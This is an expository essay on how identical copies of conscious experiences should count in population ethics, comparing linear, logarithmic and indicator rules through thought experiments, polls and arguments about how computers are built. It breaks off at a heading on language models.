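# How Identical Experiences Add Up, and What Each Answer Would Make an AI Do

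## The question and the three rules

Suppose a computer runs a program that produces ten minutes of conscious contentment in a simulated garden. A second computer, in another building, runs the same program from the same starting data. Nothing outside the program affects either run, so both computers pass through the same sequence of states and produce experiences that feel exactly the same. If the first run made the world better by some amount, how much does the second run add? It might add the same amount, a smaller amount, or nothing.

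The problem belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that ranks possible worlds by the lives and experiences in them. Philosophers could mostly ignore it while every conscious being was an animal, since animals do not come in exact copies. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, count fast and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, and they expect that a few digital minds could soon become very many if hardware allowed it. Copies would probably also be cheaper than originals. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent discusses emulations, which are software models of particular people's brains. He points out that emulating a thousand different people would take a thousand brain scans, while making a thousand emulations of one person would take only one. An efficient planner should make copies if the thousandth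 run of the same person is worth as much as the first run of somebody new, but if repeat runs are worth nothing, 999 of the thousand computers would be wasted.

All of this assumes that a program can have experiences, which nobody has established. Most writers on the question grant this for the sake of argument, because otherwise the problem wouldn't arise for programs.

### Types and copies

An experience type is everything an experience is like from the inside, including its colours, sounds, mood and thoughts. Two experiences are of the same type when those who have them could not tell them apart. A copy is one occurrence of a type, and *n* is how many copies of the type exist.

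A brain or a computer run counts as an "occurrence" if it would produce the experience were it the only one of its kind. This definition leaves open how many experiences the occurrences produce together, so the two garden runs make *n* = 2 even for someone who argues that they produce only one experience between them.

Copies can run side by side or one after another. Kent finds it hard to think of a reason to value successive runs differently from simultaneous ones, so long as all the runs are certain to finish and none has any memory of the others. Memory is the reason ordinary repetition rarely produces copies. Someone who hears a favourite song for the second time recognises it, which makes the second hearing a different experience. Chance could also make two runs differ, so Kent stipulates that every run uses the same prepared string of random numbers, so that a simulated coin toss comes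 out the same way each time.

This definition makes types very fine-grained. If one flower in the garden were a slightly different shade, the result would be a near-copy, which is strictly a new type with its own *n*.

### Counting experiences and valuing them

People who deny that the second run adds anything may hold either of two different views. They may think that there is no second experience, or that there is one but it is not worth having.

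The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute about number its standard vocabulary in *Quantity of experience* (2006). He asks us to imagine two brains in identical physical states. Duplication is the thesis that they have two indistinguishable streams of experience. Unification is the thesis that they share one stream with two physical bases, where one would have been enough. Bostrom argues for Duplication both from its consequences for ethics and from its consequences for how we learn about the world. The only explicit defender of Unification he could find was Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff claims that a person and an exact duplicate are the same person, who has both bodies.

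That is a claim about persons, which Bostrom separates from the claim about experiences. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at the same time, and two persons might conceivably share literally the same experience. The number of persons therefore doesn't determine the number of experiences, and only the number of experiences matters for what follows.

Even if Duplication is true and the garden program yields two experiences, it does not follow that two are twice as good as one. Kent points out that a person can consistently accept as fact that a later run has the first run's experiences again, yet hold that the repetition has no value. On this view, the first run has already made those ten minutes part of the universe's history, and repeating them contributes nothing. In *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, a forum question about whether to pay for a second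 identical simulation of oneself, the questioner similarly accepts Bostrom's argument that there would be two experiencers but does not think this settles whether to want the second.

The two issues are easy to confuse in practice. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai (2009) reports a strong intuition that extra copies add little, and in the discussion below the essay Dai asks where the intuition comes from. It might come entirely from a partial belief in Unification, or it might include a separate ethical judgment that two identical streams of experience are not worth twice as much as one. Dai does not know which, and many people who share the intuition probably could not say either.

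Still, the two sources require different evidence. An argument about how circuits divide might show that the garden case contains two experiences, but someone could accept the whole argument and still think repetition is worthless. And finding a universe full of copies dreary is not a reason to think it contains only one experience.

### The formula

A single formula covers all the positions:

world value = sum over types of *v* × *g*(*n*)

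Here *v* is the value of one copy of a type, positive for a good experience and negative for a painful one, and *g*(*n*) is the number by which to multiply *v* when there are *n* copies. To value a world, take each type that occurs in it, multiply the value of a single copy by *g*(*n*), and add up the results. The whole disagreement about copies is then a disagreement about *g*. Three choices of it give the three rules:

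- The linear rule sets *g*(*n*) = *n*, so that *n* copies count *n* times as much as one.
- The logarithmic rule sets *g*(*n*) = log2(1 + *n*). Each further copy adds less than the one before, but the total has no ceiling.
- The indicator rule sets *g*(*n*) = 1 if *n* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A type counts once if it occurs at all.

The "1 +" inside the logarithm makes zero copies worth zero, and the base of 2 makes one copy worth one. So *g*(1) = 1 under every rule, and people who agree on the values of *v* will rank worlds where no experience is duplicated in the same order, whichever rule they use. The rules first differ at the second copy, and the differences grow quickly after that. In the table, "next" is the value of adding one more copy to the existing *n*, in units of *v*.

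| Copies (*n*) | Linear: total | Linear: next | Logarithmic: total | Logarithmic: next | Indicator: total | Indicator: next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.585 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.585 | 0.415 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.126 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 1 | 0 |

The logarithmic column is easier to understand as doublings. Three copies are worth two units, seven are worth three, fifteen are worth four, and in general 2^*k* − 1 copies are worth *k* units. After a million copies, a second million adds about as much as the first copy did.

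If one world contains 1,000 copies of an experience worth 10, and another contains 1,000 different experiences worth 9 each, the second world is worth 9,000 under all three rules. The first is worth 10,000 under the linear rule, just under 100 under the logarithmic rule, and 10 under the indicator rule, so only the linear rule favours it.

The copies are identical and the discount applies to the world's total, so no particular copy is "the second one" in any of these sums. People in the millionth garden are just as contented as people in the first. Anyone who adopts the logarithmic or the indicator rule therefore has to accept that how good an experience is for whoever has it can differ from how much it adds to the world. Whether that difference is acceptable is one of the main points in dispute.

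### Who holds which rule

Total utilitarians are the natural defenders of the linear rule. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an introductory online textbook, defines the total view as evaluating a population by the total amount of well-being it contains. Dai therefore points out that if we value each individual independently of the others and then add up the values, each additional copy should receive full value.

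The total view is linear in experiences, but it is linear in copies only on the assumption that each copy brings a new experience. Combining the total view with Unification gives the indicator rule. William MacAskill works through this combination in *The Saturation View: some responses* (2026). An exact copy adds nothing, while a version with one background colour changed adds essentially the full value again.

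The indicator rule can also rest on a judgment of value alone, with no view about the number of experiences. Kent calls the position that repeating a life adds nothing "replication futility", and he allows that someone could reach it either way. The forum writer Tim Chan takes it as a premise and proposes exploring an ethics in which indistinguishable moments of experience have a fixed total value however many copies there are.

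Few people defend the exact logarithm. It is used here as a simple example of a wider class of rules, in which each extra copy adds less value but the total grows without limit. The square root of *n* belongs to the same class and would make a million copies worth 1,000 units, while the logarithm makes them worth about 20, so any conclusion that depends on the precise figures in the logarithmic column deserves little trust. Kent calls the general idea that repeated lives are worth less than different ones "replication inferiority" and admits he finds it hard to dismiss, but he doesn't commit to a function.

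Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, comes closer to endorsing an unbounded rule. He considers a cosmos that replays itself exactly and sets out four possibilities: the replay adds nothing, adds as much as the original, adds something less, or makes the whole worse than a single run. (The last would need a *g* that falls as *n* rises, and it plays little part in the debate over experiences.) Schwitzgebel is willing to grant that later runs make the first less special, which leads him to diminishing returns. He adds that endless replays would have infinite value if the contribution of each new one does not shrink toward zero. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because under the logarithmic rule the contributions shrink toward zero and the total still grows past every finite bound.

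Under a saturating rule, each further copy adds less, and the total approaches a ceiling. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill's draft of a theory he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, illustrates this with the function *x*/(*x* + 1), which climbs toward 1 but never reaches it.

### Diminishing returns in copies and in money

Economists and utilitarians already use logarithms to relate resources to welfare, which is easy to confuse with the use here. Self-reported happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so a given sum adds less to a rich person's happiness than to a poor person's. *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* builds a small model on this fact. A world divides 100 units of resources equally among its people, and each person's welfare is the base-10 logarithm of what they receive, so a life with one unit has neutral value. Ten people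 then have a total welfare of 10, while 99 people, each barely above the neutral point, have a total of about 0.4. Total welfare peaks at about 16, with a population of around 37.

That model applies the logarithm within each person's life, then adds the results across people. If all 37 were exact copies of one another, the total would still be 16, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether they differ. In the formula above, diminishing returns to resources affect *v*, and diminishing returns to copies affect *g*. A person can accept either without the other, and many total utilitarians accept the first and reject the second.

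The usual explanation for diminishing marginal utility in economics doesn't carry over to copies. Kent observes that we value the eleventh orange less than the first because we grow tired of oranges. But nobody grows tired of the eleventh emulation of Alice, his example of a copied person, since by stipulation nobody outside interacts with her. Alice can't tire of her own life either, because no run of it remembers any other. Kent keeps his intuition against copies anyway, but anyone who discounts them needs a reason other than satiation.

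### Two kinds of AI system

The choice of *g* would have practical effects if an AI system could create experiences, and those effects would depend on how the system acquired its goals.

A welfare-maximising system is an AI whose objective is a fixed formula for total welfare. Its designers have to write some version of *g* into the formula, even if they never think about copies, because adding up welfare across all the minds the system creates is the linear rule. Kent worries that well-intentioned research might inadvertently produce an optimiser that finds the human life that is easiest to emulate and runs it everywhere.

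A value-learning system is an AI that infers what to pursue from human choices, statements or ratings. Its designers don't specify *g*, so it has to extrapolate how much weight to give copies from the behaviour of people who have hardly ever had to choose between a copy and something new. One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay preferred this approach, arguing that human values are a mass of irreducible data and that theorising about their content is nearly useless. Dai agreed that somebody should pursue it and asked how anyone would know that a subtle bug had not corrupted the preferences the machine extracted.

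## Judgments about exact copies: thought experiments and polls

Real choices between copies and new experiences are rare, so philosophers and forum writers invent them. A judgment about an invented case is evidence about *g* only if it depends on the number of copies. Most of the cases also involve a gamble, a death or a price, any of which could produce the same judgment. It therefore helps to work out what each rule predicts before looking at what people say.

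### Pain, joy and swapped brains

In Bostrom's main case for counting copies, someone is deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If the copy would not add to the amount of painful experience, the pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds that far-fetched. Torturing a person surely doesn't become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

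Bostrom uses the case to support Duplication, but it is equally a problem for anyone who reaches the indicator rule by accepting that there are two pains and giving the second no weight. The logarithmic rule avoids this problem because a second copy still adds 0.585 times as much badness as the first. So the case counts against the indicator rule but doesn't favor either of the other two, at least when there are few copies.

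It is not a clean test even of that, because copying a brain in agony is cruel, and people condemn cruelty as well as pain. Not everyone shares Bostrom's reaction, either. One commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* disagreed with his remark about torture, regarding two synchronised copies of a tortured mind as one individual in two places. The commenter thought two copies were worse than one only because they might diverge.

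Bostrom also asks what Unification would mean for your own brain. It might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence of states that some distant brain has already gone through. This sounds absurd partly because it describes the redundant brain as switched off. A defender of Unification can say that both brains produce the experience jointly and that neither is ever without experience. It would still be odd that pricking your finger might not add to the world's total pain, as in the copied-pain case.

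A similar objection involves a pleasant experience. Suppose you have just enjoyed an afternoon, and a being who is never wrong tells you that yours wasn't worth much because somebody else had exactly the same experience last week. You would probably answer that you were there and it was good. That answer seems right, and it is consistent with all three rules, since they all give every copy the same *v*. The objection counts against discounting only if whatever is good for somebody must add its full amount to the world, which is the point in dispute.

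Zuboff argues for Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, then another part, until all the matter has changed ends. Suppose you were one of the brains at the start. As Bostrom reconstructs the reasoning, you never moved across the table, yet you are on the other side at the end, so you must have been on both sides all along.

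Bostrom replies that this does not undermine Duplication. At every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each having an experience just like the other's. Whether we say that the two brains traded places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter, there are two experiences.

### Replays, spare computers and a cinema ticket

The forum post *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* imagines a god, or a graduate student running a simulation, who watches somebody live through the worst ten minutes of their life, then rewinds the deterministic universe and replays those minutes twice. Have the replays harmed the sufferer? Three runs are three times as bad as one under the linear rule, twice as bad under the logarithmic rule, and no worse under the indicator rule.

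Pain that leaves no memory still hurts while it lasts, and how much pain there was is a separate question from whether someone's life went worse. The replays can seem harmless because the sufferer remembers only one run, and life afterwards goes exactly as it would have anyway. The word "rewind" also suggests that the watcher has undone the earlier run. Anyone who pictures it that way is denying that *n* is three, which is different from giving the later runs less weight.

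The same post describes a transporter that leaves two versions of a traveller and destroys one of them. The author feels fine about this if it happens within 0.01 nanoseconds, but less fine if it happens after a day, when the versions have become different people. At the end of the post, the author nevertheless gives up the discount for copies, unable to reconcile it with how expected-value calculations treat probability.

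A plainer case needs no god. One computer is already running a happy simulated person and will go on doing so reliably. How much would you pay for a second computer beside it, running the same program in step? To some people any payment seems absurd, like paying to double every transistor in the first machine. (Whether doubled transistors would even amount to a second copy is a separate question about hardware.)

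However, people's judgments about whether they would pay for the second run mostly reflect what they would get from it. The second run gives the outside world no new information, so it benefits only the person inside, who isn't paying. Someone could refuse to buy the second computer while believing that the second life is as good as the first, just as most people pay little for the happiness of strangers they will never hear of.

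In a comment on Dai's essay, an AI walks into a cinema where a film worth 100 units of value costs 10. For 1,000 units, the owner will clone the AI ten thousand times, show the film to every clone, and merge the clones back into one. The commenter claims that a "sane" AI would decline this special offer. The ordinary ticket yields a net 90. The special offer yields a net 999,000 under the linear rule and about 329 under the logarithmic rule, so an AI following either rule would accept it. Only an AI following the indicator rule, under which the offer yields a net loss of 900, would decline.

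So if the judgment is sound, it also counts against the logarithm. But the merger leaves the AI with a single memory of the film, so it ends up no better off than if it had bought one ticket. An AI that cared only about its own future would decline to buy extra tickets, however much the clones' enjoyment was worth.

### Dai's hundred simulations

Wei Dai's case from 2009 comes closer to a measurement. Omega, the all-knowing being who appears in many such puzzles, tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation. A hundred identical copies of it are running in step across the universe, and the organisation that maintains the servers has nearly run out of money. It has two options:

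- Option A is to shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running until the universe ends.
- Option B is to stake the remaining money on a fair gamble at 99 to 1. If the organisation wins, it keeps all 100 copies running, and if it loses, it shuts them all down.

The organisation follows a version of utilitarianism and is indifferent, so Omega lets you choose. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would.

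If one copy of the simulation is worth one unit, option A is worth one unit under every rule, because *g*(1) = 1. Option B is worth *g*(100)/100 units.

| | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one copy for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: a 1% chance of keeping 100 copies | 1 | 0.067 | 0.01 |
| Chance of winning at which B would equal A | 1% | 15% | 100% |

Only the linear rule produces the organisation's indifference. A strict preference for A, taken at face value, means that 100 copies are worth less than 100 times one copy, but it doesn't show how much less. Somebody who valued the 100 copies at 99 times one copy would pick A, and so would somebody who gave no value to any copy after the first.

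It would be better to ask people how likely the gamble would have to be to succeed before they took it. The break-even chance, in the last row of the table, is 1/*g*(100), so their answers would show how much they think 100 copies are worth. An answer near 15% would fit the logarithm, and a refusal to gamble at any odds would fit the indicator rule.

The original case has a weakness: its two options tie under the linear rule, so any small consideration can decide between them. One commenter finds it very intuitive that 100 copies have 100 times as much experience, but still argues for A. The commenter reasons that even if you are 99% sure that guaranteeing a surviving copy has no benefit, you give up nothing by choosing the guarantee, so you may as well take it.

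### Other reasons to choose A

Several commenters explain the preference without discounting copies. One cites risk aversion, preferring a certain good to a 1% chance of a hundred times as much. Another replies that people are risk averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. Anyone who is risk averse about simulations would therefore still have to explain why the first simulation is worth more than the hundredth, which is the problem Dai started with.

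That reply works for the textbook kind of risk aversion, which is the same thing as diminishing returns. It doesn't cover people who dislike risk in itself and would rather save one stranger for certain than take a 1% chance of saving a hundred. A control would replace the hundred copies with a hundred *different* simulated worlds that are equally good. A and B would then have equal value under all three rules, so anyone who still chose A would be reacting to the gamble.

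Fear of death might also explain the preference for A. A commenter argues that this preference is self-interested and that a purely impartial utilitarian would be indifferent. But if you might be in any of the hundred simulations, your own run has a 1% chance of continuing under either A or B. A is safer only if any copy's survival is as good for you as your own.

The philosopher Derek Parfit held something close to that view. Kent recounts that Parfit thought being survived by two duplicates would be about as good as ordinary survival, and summed up the contrast with death as "Two does not equal zero." For the original person, having no survivors is terrible and having two is about as good as having one, which is the same pattern as the indicator rule. But Parfit's view is about what matters in survival, so someone could accept it and still think that two streams of happiness are twice as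 good as one.

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that two copies of an AI system with the same commitments have the same interests. If welfare depends on agency or desires, deleting the original after it migrates to new hardware need not frustrate any interest, since its projects continue. The paper makes an exception for an agent committed to the survival of its particular realization, and it allows that theories based on sentience may count every copy separately. So people may see almost no loss in option A if they think of Dai's simulations as carrying on human projects, but 99 losses if they think of them as streams of feeling.

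A surviving copy is also a backup. One commenter compares the simulations to a hundred copies of an ancient text, which anybody can reprint as long as one remains. A reply in the thread stipulates that the organisation can archive the data cheaply under either option. Without that stipulation, even a firm believer in the linear rule would value option A because it could allow the other 99 to be restarted one day.

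One commenter raises a more general doubt. Our intuitions evolved where nobody could copy a person, so we shouldn't expect them to be reliable here. The commenter then imagines that somebody richer is running another 50 copies of the same simulation, all of them safe. The commenter thinks indifference between A and B looks more reasonable in that case, and concludes that indifference in the original case is "counterintuitive but not wrong."

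But anyone who discounts copies should expect the preference to fade. With 50 copies safe, A leaves 51 copies, and B leaves either 150 or 50. The commenter also mentions an option C, in which the organisation turns off all its servers and spends the money on a good time.

| With 50 other copies safe | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep one more | 51 | 5.700 | 1 |
| B: gamble on keeping 100 more | 51 | 5.688 | 1 |
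| C: turn off all 100 | 50 | 5.672 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic rule, A's advantage over B falls from 0.93 to about 0.01, and under the indicator rule it disappears. The fading is therefore no evidence that the original preference was a mistake.

The commenter still regards option C as worse than A and B, and takes this as a sign that the argument has not gone too far. But under the indicator rule, once 50 copies are safe, turning off the other hundred is no loss. Someone who is indifferent between A and B but objects to C is reasoning in line with the linear rule.

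A few people reject Dai's starting point. "Speak for yourself," one wrote of the intuition that extra copies add little. Another, commenting thirteen years later, thought B was obviously correct. They called the certain killing of 99 beings more horrible than a gamble that might save everyone, and found it nobler to face the risk together than to hope to be the one survivor. Those reasons concern guilt and solidarity, so we can learn as little from them about the value of copies as from the other side's risk aversion. Dai reported only that most commenters seemed to prefer A.

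### Choices without a gamble

Some cases remove the risk. In one, from a comment on Dai's essay, there are nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, all equally well off, and you have to kill eight of the ten. The commenter expects you to kill eight Bobs instead of picking at random. That leaves one Bob and one Alice, worth 2 units under every rule. Killing Alice and seven Bobs leaves two Bobs, worth 2 under the linear rule, 1.585 under the logarithmic rule and 1 under the indicator rule. Risk can't explain a preference for sparing Alice, but the two outcomes are again equal under the linear rule, so a very slight fondness for variety would be enough to explain it.

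*Population ethics and the value of variety*, another forum post, has the same limitation. It compares ten people who are exactly alike with ten who are all different. All twenty are equally happy, but the author finds the second group more valuable. The author also finds it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one.

A commenter on that post improves the test by breaking the tie, so that you can rescue either 11 identical people or 10 different ones. The linear rule counts the identical people as 11, the logarithmic rule as about 3.6, and the indicator rule as 1. All three count the different people as 10, so only the linear rule favors saving the 11. The commenter would save the 11 too, because they would argue that there is one more of them, and they probably don't mind that copies of them exist. Someone else in the discussion finds it plausible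 that identical people would value themselves less. If there were a hundred of them and one different person, they might prefer to save the different person over one of their own.

However, the phrase "identical people" is ambiguous. Most of us will picture something like twins, who look alike but do different things and so have different experiences. As another commenter points out, people who are only superficially similar are probably not alike enough for any discount to apply. A judgment that all 11 count fully may therefore be correct about near-copies but have no bearing on exact copies.

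*The Saturation View* sets a stricter test. It compares a world of vastly many very different people with excellent lives to a world with the same number of people, all copies of the best-off person in the first. Everyone in the second world is at least as well off as anyone in the first, so the linear rule ranks it higher, yet MacAskill judges the varied world better. He considers two ways to explain this away: variety is useful for learning and exploration, and creating many kinds of life is a sensible hedge when we are unsure what has value. He thinks both have some force but still finds the world of copies worse. This is one philosopher's report of his own intuition, and he is arguing for a theory that accommodates it.

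### Polls and experiments

There is very little evidence about what people in general think. The most direct source is a June 2010 poll on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The pseudonymous writer Roko asked readers how valuable it would be to create extra identical copies of themselves, each in its own computational world and unable to interact with the original. To gauge this value, Roko asked whether they would dig a trench with a pickaxe for a day, a month or a year to create one copy. Roko also asked whether ten copies would be ten times as good as one.

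Roko (2010), in *MWI, copies and probability*, reported that the "overwhelming opinion" was that such copies were not of much value, whether they stay in lockstep or merely have the same range of possible futures. Roko did not say how many people voted or how their answers were split. The voters were also self-selected, on the forum where Dai's essay had appeared the year before.

Some readers were answering a different question. Roko quotes a reader called Sly, who placed zero value on a copy that didn't interact with him because it was "indistinguishable from a copy of someone else that is non-interacting." Sly apparently gave no value to anyone he could never meet, copy or not, so we can't infer anything about *g* from his answer. Another reader would dig for a day to get one copy and a couple of hours for the next, then stop. The reader attributed this apparent steep drop in value to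 uncertainty about how the universe works, which made a spare self vaguely reassuring. At the other extreme, one reader valued copies' lives as much as their own and would dig for as many years to create a copy as to avoid dying.

Most published experiments about duplicated people concern identity. Many philosophers have assumed that our concept of a person rules out being in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this in a series of studies, and participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places. *Putting your money where your self is* asked 1,525 people recruited online to imagine a hyperspace accident that would split them into two successors. Each successor received different attributes of the original, such as memories, personality, body, friends or possessions. Participants divided compensation money between the successors or ruled on their inheritance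 claims, and many identified the original with both.

If people readily see two bodies as one person, they may treat a surviving copy as the survival of that person, which would help explain the preference for Dai's option A. Neither result shows how many experiences people think there are or what a second one is worth, and the successors in the hyperspace study were not exact copies.

Some of the resistance to copies may be plain unease. *The clone devaluation effect* reports experiments in which people rated how eerie they found images of people with duplicated faces. In one analysis, 99 participants who recognised everyone shown found the images much less eerie when the matching faces belonged to real twins. The difference was not significant among ten participants who recognised nobody, but that group is too small to establish much. The researchers conclude that the eeriness comes more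 from duplicated identities than from duplicated features. Such a reaction could make a world full of copies seem bad whatever the copies were feeling, but the experiment did not measure moral judgments.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who compared populations that differed in size and in how happy their members were. Participants judged it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. This suggests that ordinary people give some value to additional happy lives, but the people they had in mind were presumably all different. A preference for 2,000 happy people over 1,000 is compatible with all three rules unless the question specifies that some of the people are copies.

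Surveys about digital minds face the same issue. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, considered whether to include an assumption about what counts as one digital mind. Without one, two experts who expect the same machines could report very different numbers of minds, if one counts a thousand identical runs as a thousand minds and the other counts them as one. MacAskill is commissioning research on people's intuitions about population ethics, but it concerns lives in which great joy and great suffering nearly cancel out, not copies.

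## What counts as a second copy: arguments from how computers are built

The two garden computers stood in separate buildings, so it was easy to count two runs. Runs are harder to count on most real hardware. Servers repeat one another's work, processors switch rapidly between many users' requests, and engineers add spare circuits that do the same job at the same time. We can't apply the linear or logarithmic rule to these cases without a number *n*, and the physical facts may not always determine one.

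### Splitting a wire

Bostrom approaches the problem by turning one computer into two in small steps. He takes Duplication as established at this point, and he imagines a program that simulates a mind together with its surroundings, running on a computer with copper wires. He does the following to one of the wires:

1. Signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. Bostrom imagines a plane running lengthwise through the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
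3. He slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
4. He cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each half has the current and voltage that the whole wire had.

Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate (a component that performs one elementary operation) produces two computers running the same program. There was one stream of experience at the start and, given Duplication, there are two at the end. The imaginary plane can't have created the second stream, and step 4 only moves apart two computers that already worked separately. Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins when the insulation is added.

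The insulation changes what the current would have done under other conditions, but not what it does during this run. Before step 3, an obstacle in the upper half of the wire would have sent current around it through the lower half. After step 3, the two halves of the computer would behave differently if they received different inputs. This suggests a physical test for *n*, which is to count the systems that could respond independently of one another.

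However, the construction only shows where the second stream begins for someone who already accepts that there are two at the end. A believer in Unification can say there is one stream throughout. It is also hard to believe that a sheet of plastic that changes no signal could double the amount of pain in the world. If it doesn't, *Is brain size morally relevant* explains, each half must be worth half as much as the original, so the thick-wired computer must have been worth twice as much as a thin-wired one all along. The essay adds that it would be similarly odd if cutting a large painting into four pieces multiplied its value by four.

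The essay leans toward Bostrom's view that the thickness of the wires matters little, if at all. It also reports that another writer, Almond, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar case, assigning more value to a mind whose hardware has more redundancy. The objection to Almond that nobody inside the computer could notice thicker wires would count equally against Duplication, because nobody inside could notice a second computer either. Bostrom needs the independence test to explain why a second computer adds experience and thicker wires do not.

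### Doubling every transistor

If doubling every transistor in a computer is worthless, why should a second computer running in step with it be worth anything?

Bostrom considers a circuit in which every component has a twin beside it, and the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. If one twin failed, the circuit would still perform the same computation. Only the smallest steps of the computation happen twice, such as reading a single bit from memory, and Bostrom thinks these are far too simple to produce an experience. So doubling the components this way adds no experience, but a second computer running the entire computation does.

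Between these two extremes, the twins could run separately for two components before merging, for two thousand, or for a large part of the program. Bostrom says that an experience exists twice when the separate stretch of circuitry is extensive enough to have generated the experience on its own and stays separate for long enough. At intermediate stages, only part of the stream exists twice, perhaps with two experiences of the garden's colours and one of its mood.

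This gives a criterion but no way to apply it, since nobody knows the smallest computation that can produce an experience. Suppose two processors run the garden program side by side, and a circuit regularly merges their results to remove errors. If it merges them after every operation, there is one experience. If it merges them once an hour, there are two, at least for most of the hour. If it merges them every tenth of a second, the answer depends on how long a computation must run to produce an experience.

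So the comparison with transistors doesn't show that the second computer adds no experience, though it may still reflect a judgment that the second experience isn't worth paying for.

### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom also considers insulating the halves more gradually, starting with a sheet throughout the computer that is too thin to block any current and slowly thickening it. He models the imperfect sheet as a set of random devices, each of which lets a signal cross with probability *P*. If each device settles into one position before the program starts, some parts of the computer are insulated and others are not, and the criterion for partly separate circuits applies.

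If the devices keep changing, a large *P* will normally produce so many links between the halves that they act as one computer. But on a very rare run, every device might happen to block every signal, and the halves would be separate throughout, though only by luck. One could argue that a system carries out a computation only if it is reliable to some extent. Since reliability comes in degrees, the number of experiences might too, so it could be a fraction such as 1.78.

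The same puzzle arises with a single computer. A working AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines a gate that has only a 99% chance of giving the right output. A computer built from such gates would complete a thousand operations without error about once in 23,000 attempts. Suppose it does so while running a program that would produce an experience on an ordinary computer.

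The gates in Bostrom's main case are unreliable by nature and contain no reliable mechanism that a fault could disable. If they did, we could say that the program ran normally when no fault occurred, and that the computer only mimicked the program when faults disabled some of the mechanisms and random outputs happened to be correct. We can imagine a series of computers whose gates get slightly less reliable each time, from perfect gates to coin tosses. The first computer has the experience and the last does not, but Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny change in reliability could remove a complete experience. He also rules out a gradual loss of fragments of the experience, because every part of the computation is equally unreliable.

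He concludes that the quantity of experience falls while its quality stays the same. A computer might produce 0.85 of an experience without the colours in it being duller or the pains milder. There would be less pain in the sense that there is less when one person has a particular pain than when two people do.

Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a different account of such intermediate cases. The fading qualia argument concerns a brain whose neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips. On Mogensen's account, it becomes indeterminate whether the system has the experience, and gradually less true that it does. This is not the same as there being less experience. As Mogensen points out, "Someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is. He also asks whether the quality of the experience stays the same until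 the quantity reaches exactly zero. If so, a rich experience still disappears suddenly. Bostrom could reply that the amount lost at the last step is tiny, much as a stick can shrink to nothing without any jump in its length.

Bostrom considers that the number of experiences may be indeterminate. He suggests that we could then refine our concept of a mind by adopting fractional numbers. But if we adopt fractions because our old concept was too imprecise, it is unclear why the moral weight of a pain should depend on them.

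At *n* = 0.85, the linear rule gives 0.85 and the logarithmic rule gives about 0.89. The indicator rule's formula gives zero whenever *n* is below 1, which conflicts with its description in words, where a type counts once if it occurs at all. No physical component is perfectly reliable, so if quantity depends on reliability, the formula might assign no value to any experience that occurs on just one computer. A defender of the indicator rule could change the formula so that the total rises with *n* up to 1 and then stays constant. On Mogensen's account, *n* does not take the value 0.85, whichever rule is used.

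### Loops, reruns and long experiences

Counting over time is straightforward when each run has a clear beginning and end, as in Kent's case of one computer emulating Alice's whole life *N* times in succession. It is less clear how to count a continuous stream that repeats itself.

Suppose a program produces ten seconds of contentment, resets itself, and repeats this for an hour, making 360 copies of a ten-second experience. A second program produces an uninterrupted hour of contentment, but the feeling is so uniform, and the program retains so little memory, that every ten seconds feels exactly like the last. Is the second program's hour one long experience or 360 copies of a short one? The table shows the value of the hour if ten seconds are worth one unit.

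| How we count the uniform hour | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour-long experience | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| 360 copies of a ten-second experience | 360 | 8.5 | 1 |

The linear rule gives the same answer either way, but anyone who discounts copies has to say how long an experience lasts, and the hardware doesn't determine that. Memory usually prevents this problem for humans, but a very simple digital mind might lack such memory.

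Two experiences may start out identical and then diverge. For example, two hour-long runs might match for the first thirty minutes, with each minute worth one unit. Compared as whole runs, they are different types and are worth 120 units together under every rule. Compared minute by minute, they share a half hour that occurs twice, and the total is 120 under the linear rule, about 107.5 under the logarithmic rule and 90 under the indicator rule.

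Copies of a program can also run at different speeds. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen distinguishes subjective from objective time and notes that future digital persons might experience time very differently from us. If the garden program ran at half speed, it would take twenty minutes to produce what feels like ten. Nobody inside could tell, so the slow run and the fast run are copies of one type. If *v* depends only on how the experience feels from the inside, both runs have the same value. A formula that multiplied contentment by clock time would give the slow run twice the value, and an operator could double the total by halving the processor's speed.

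### What to count in a language model

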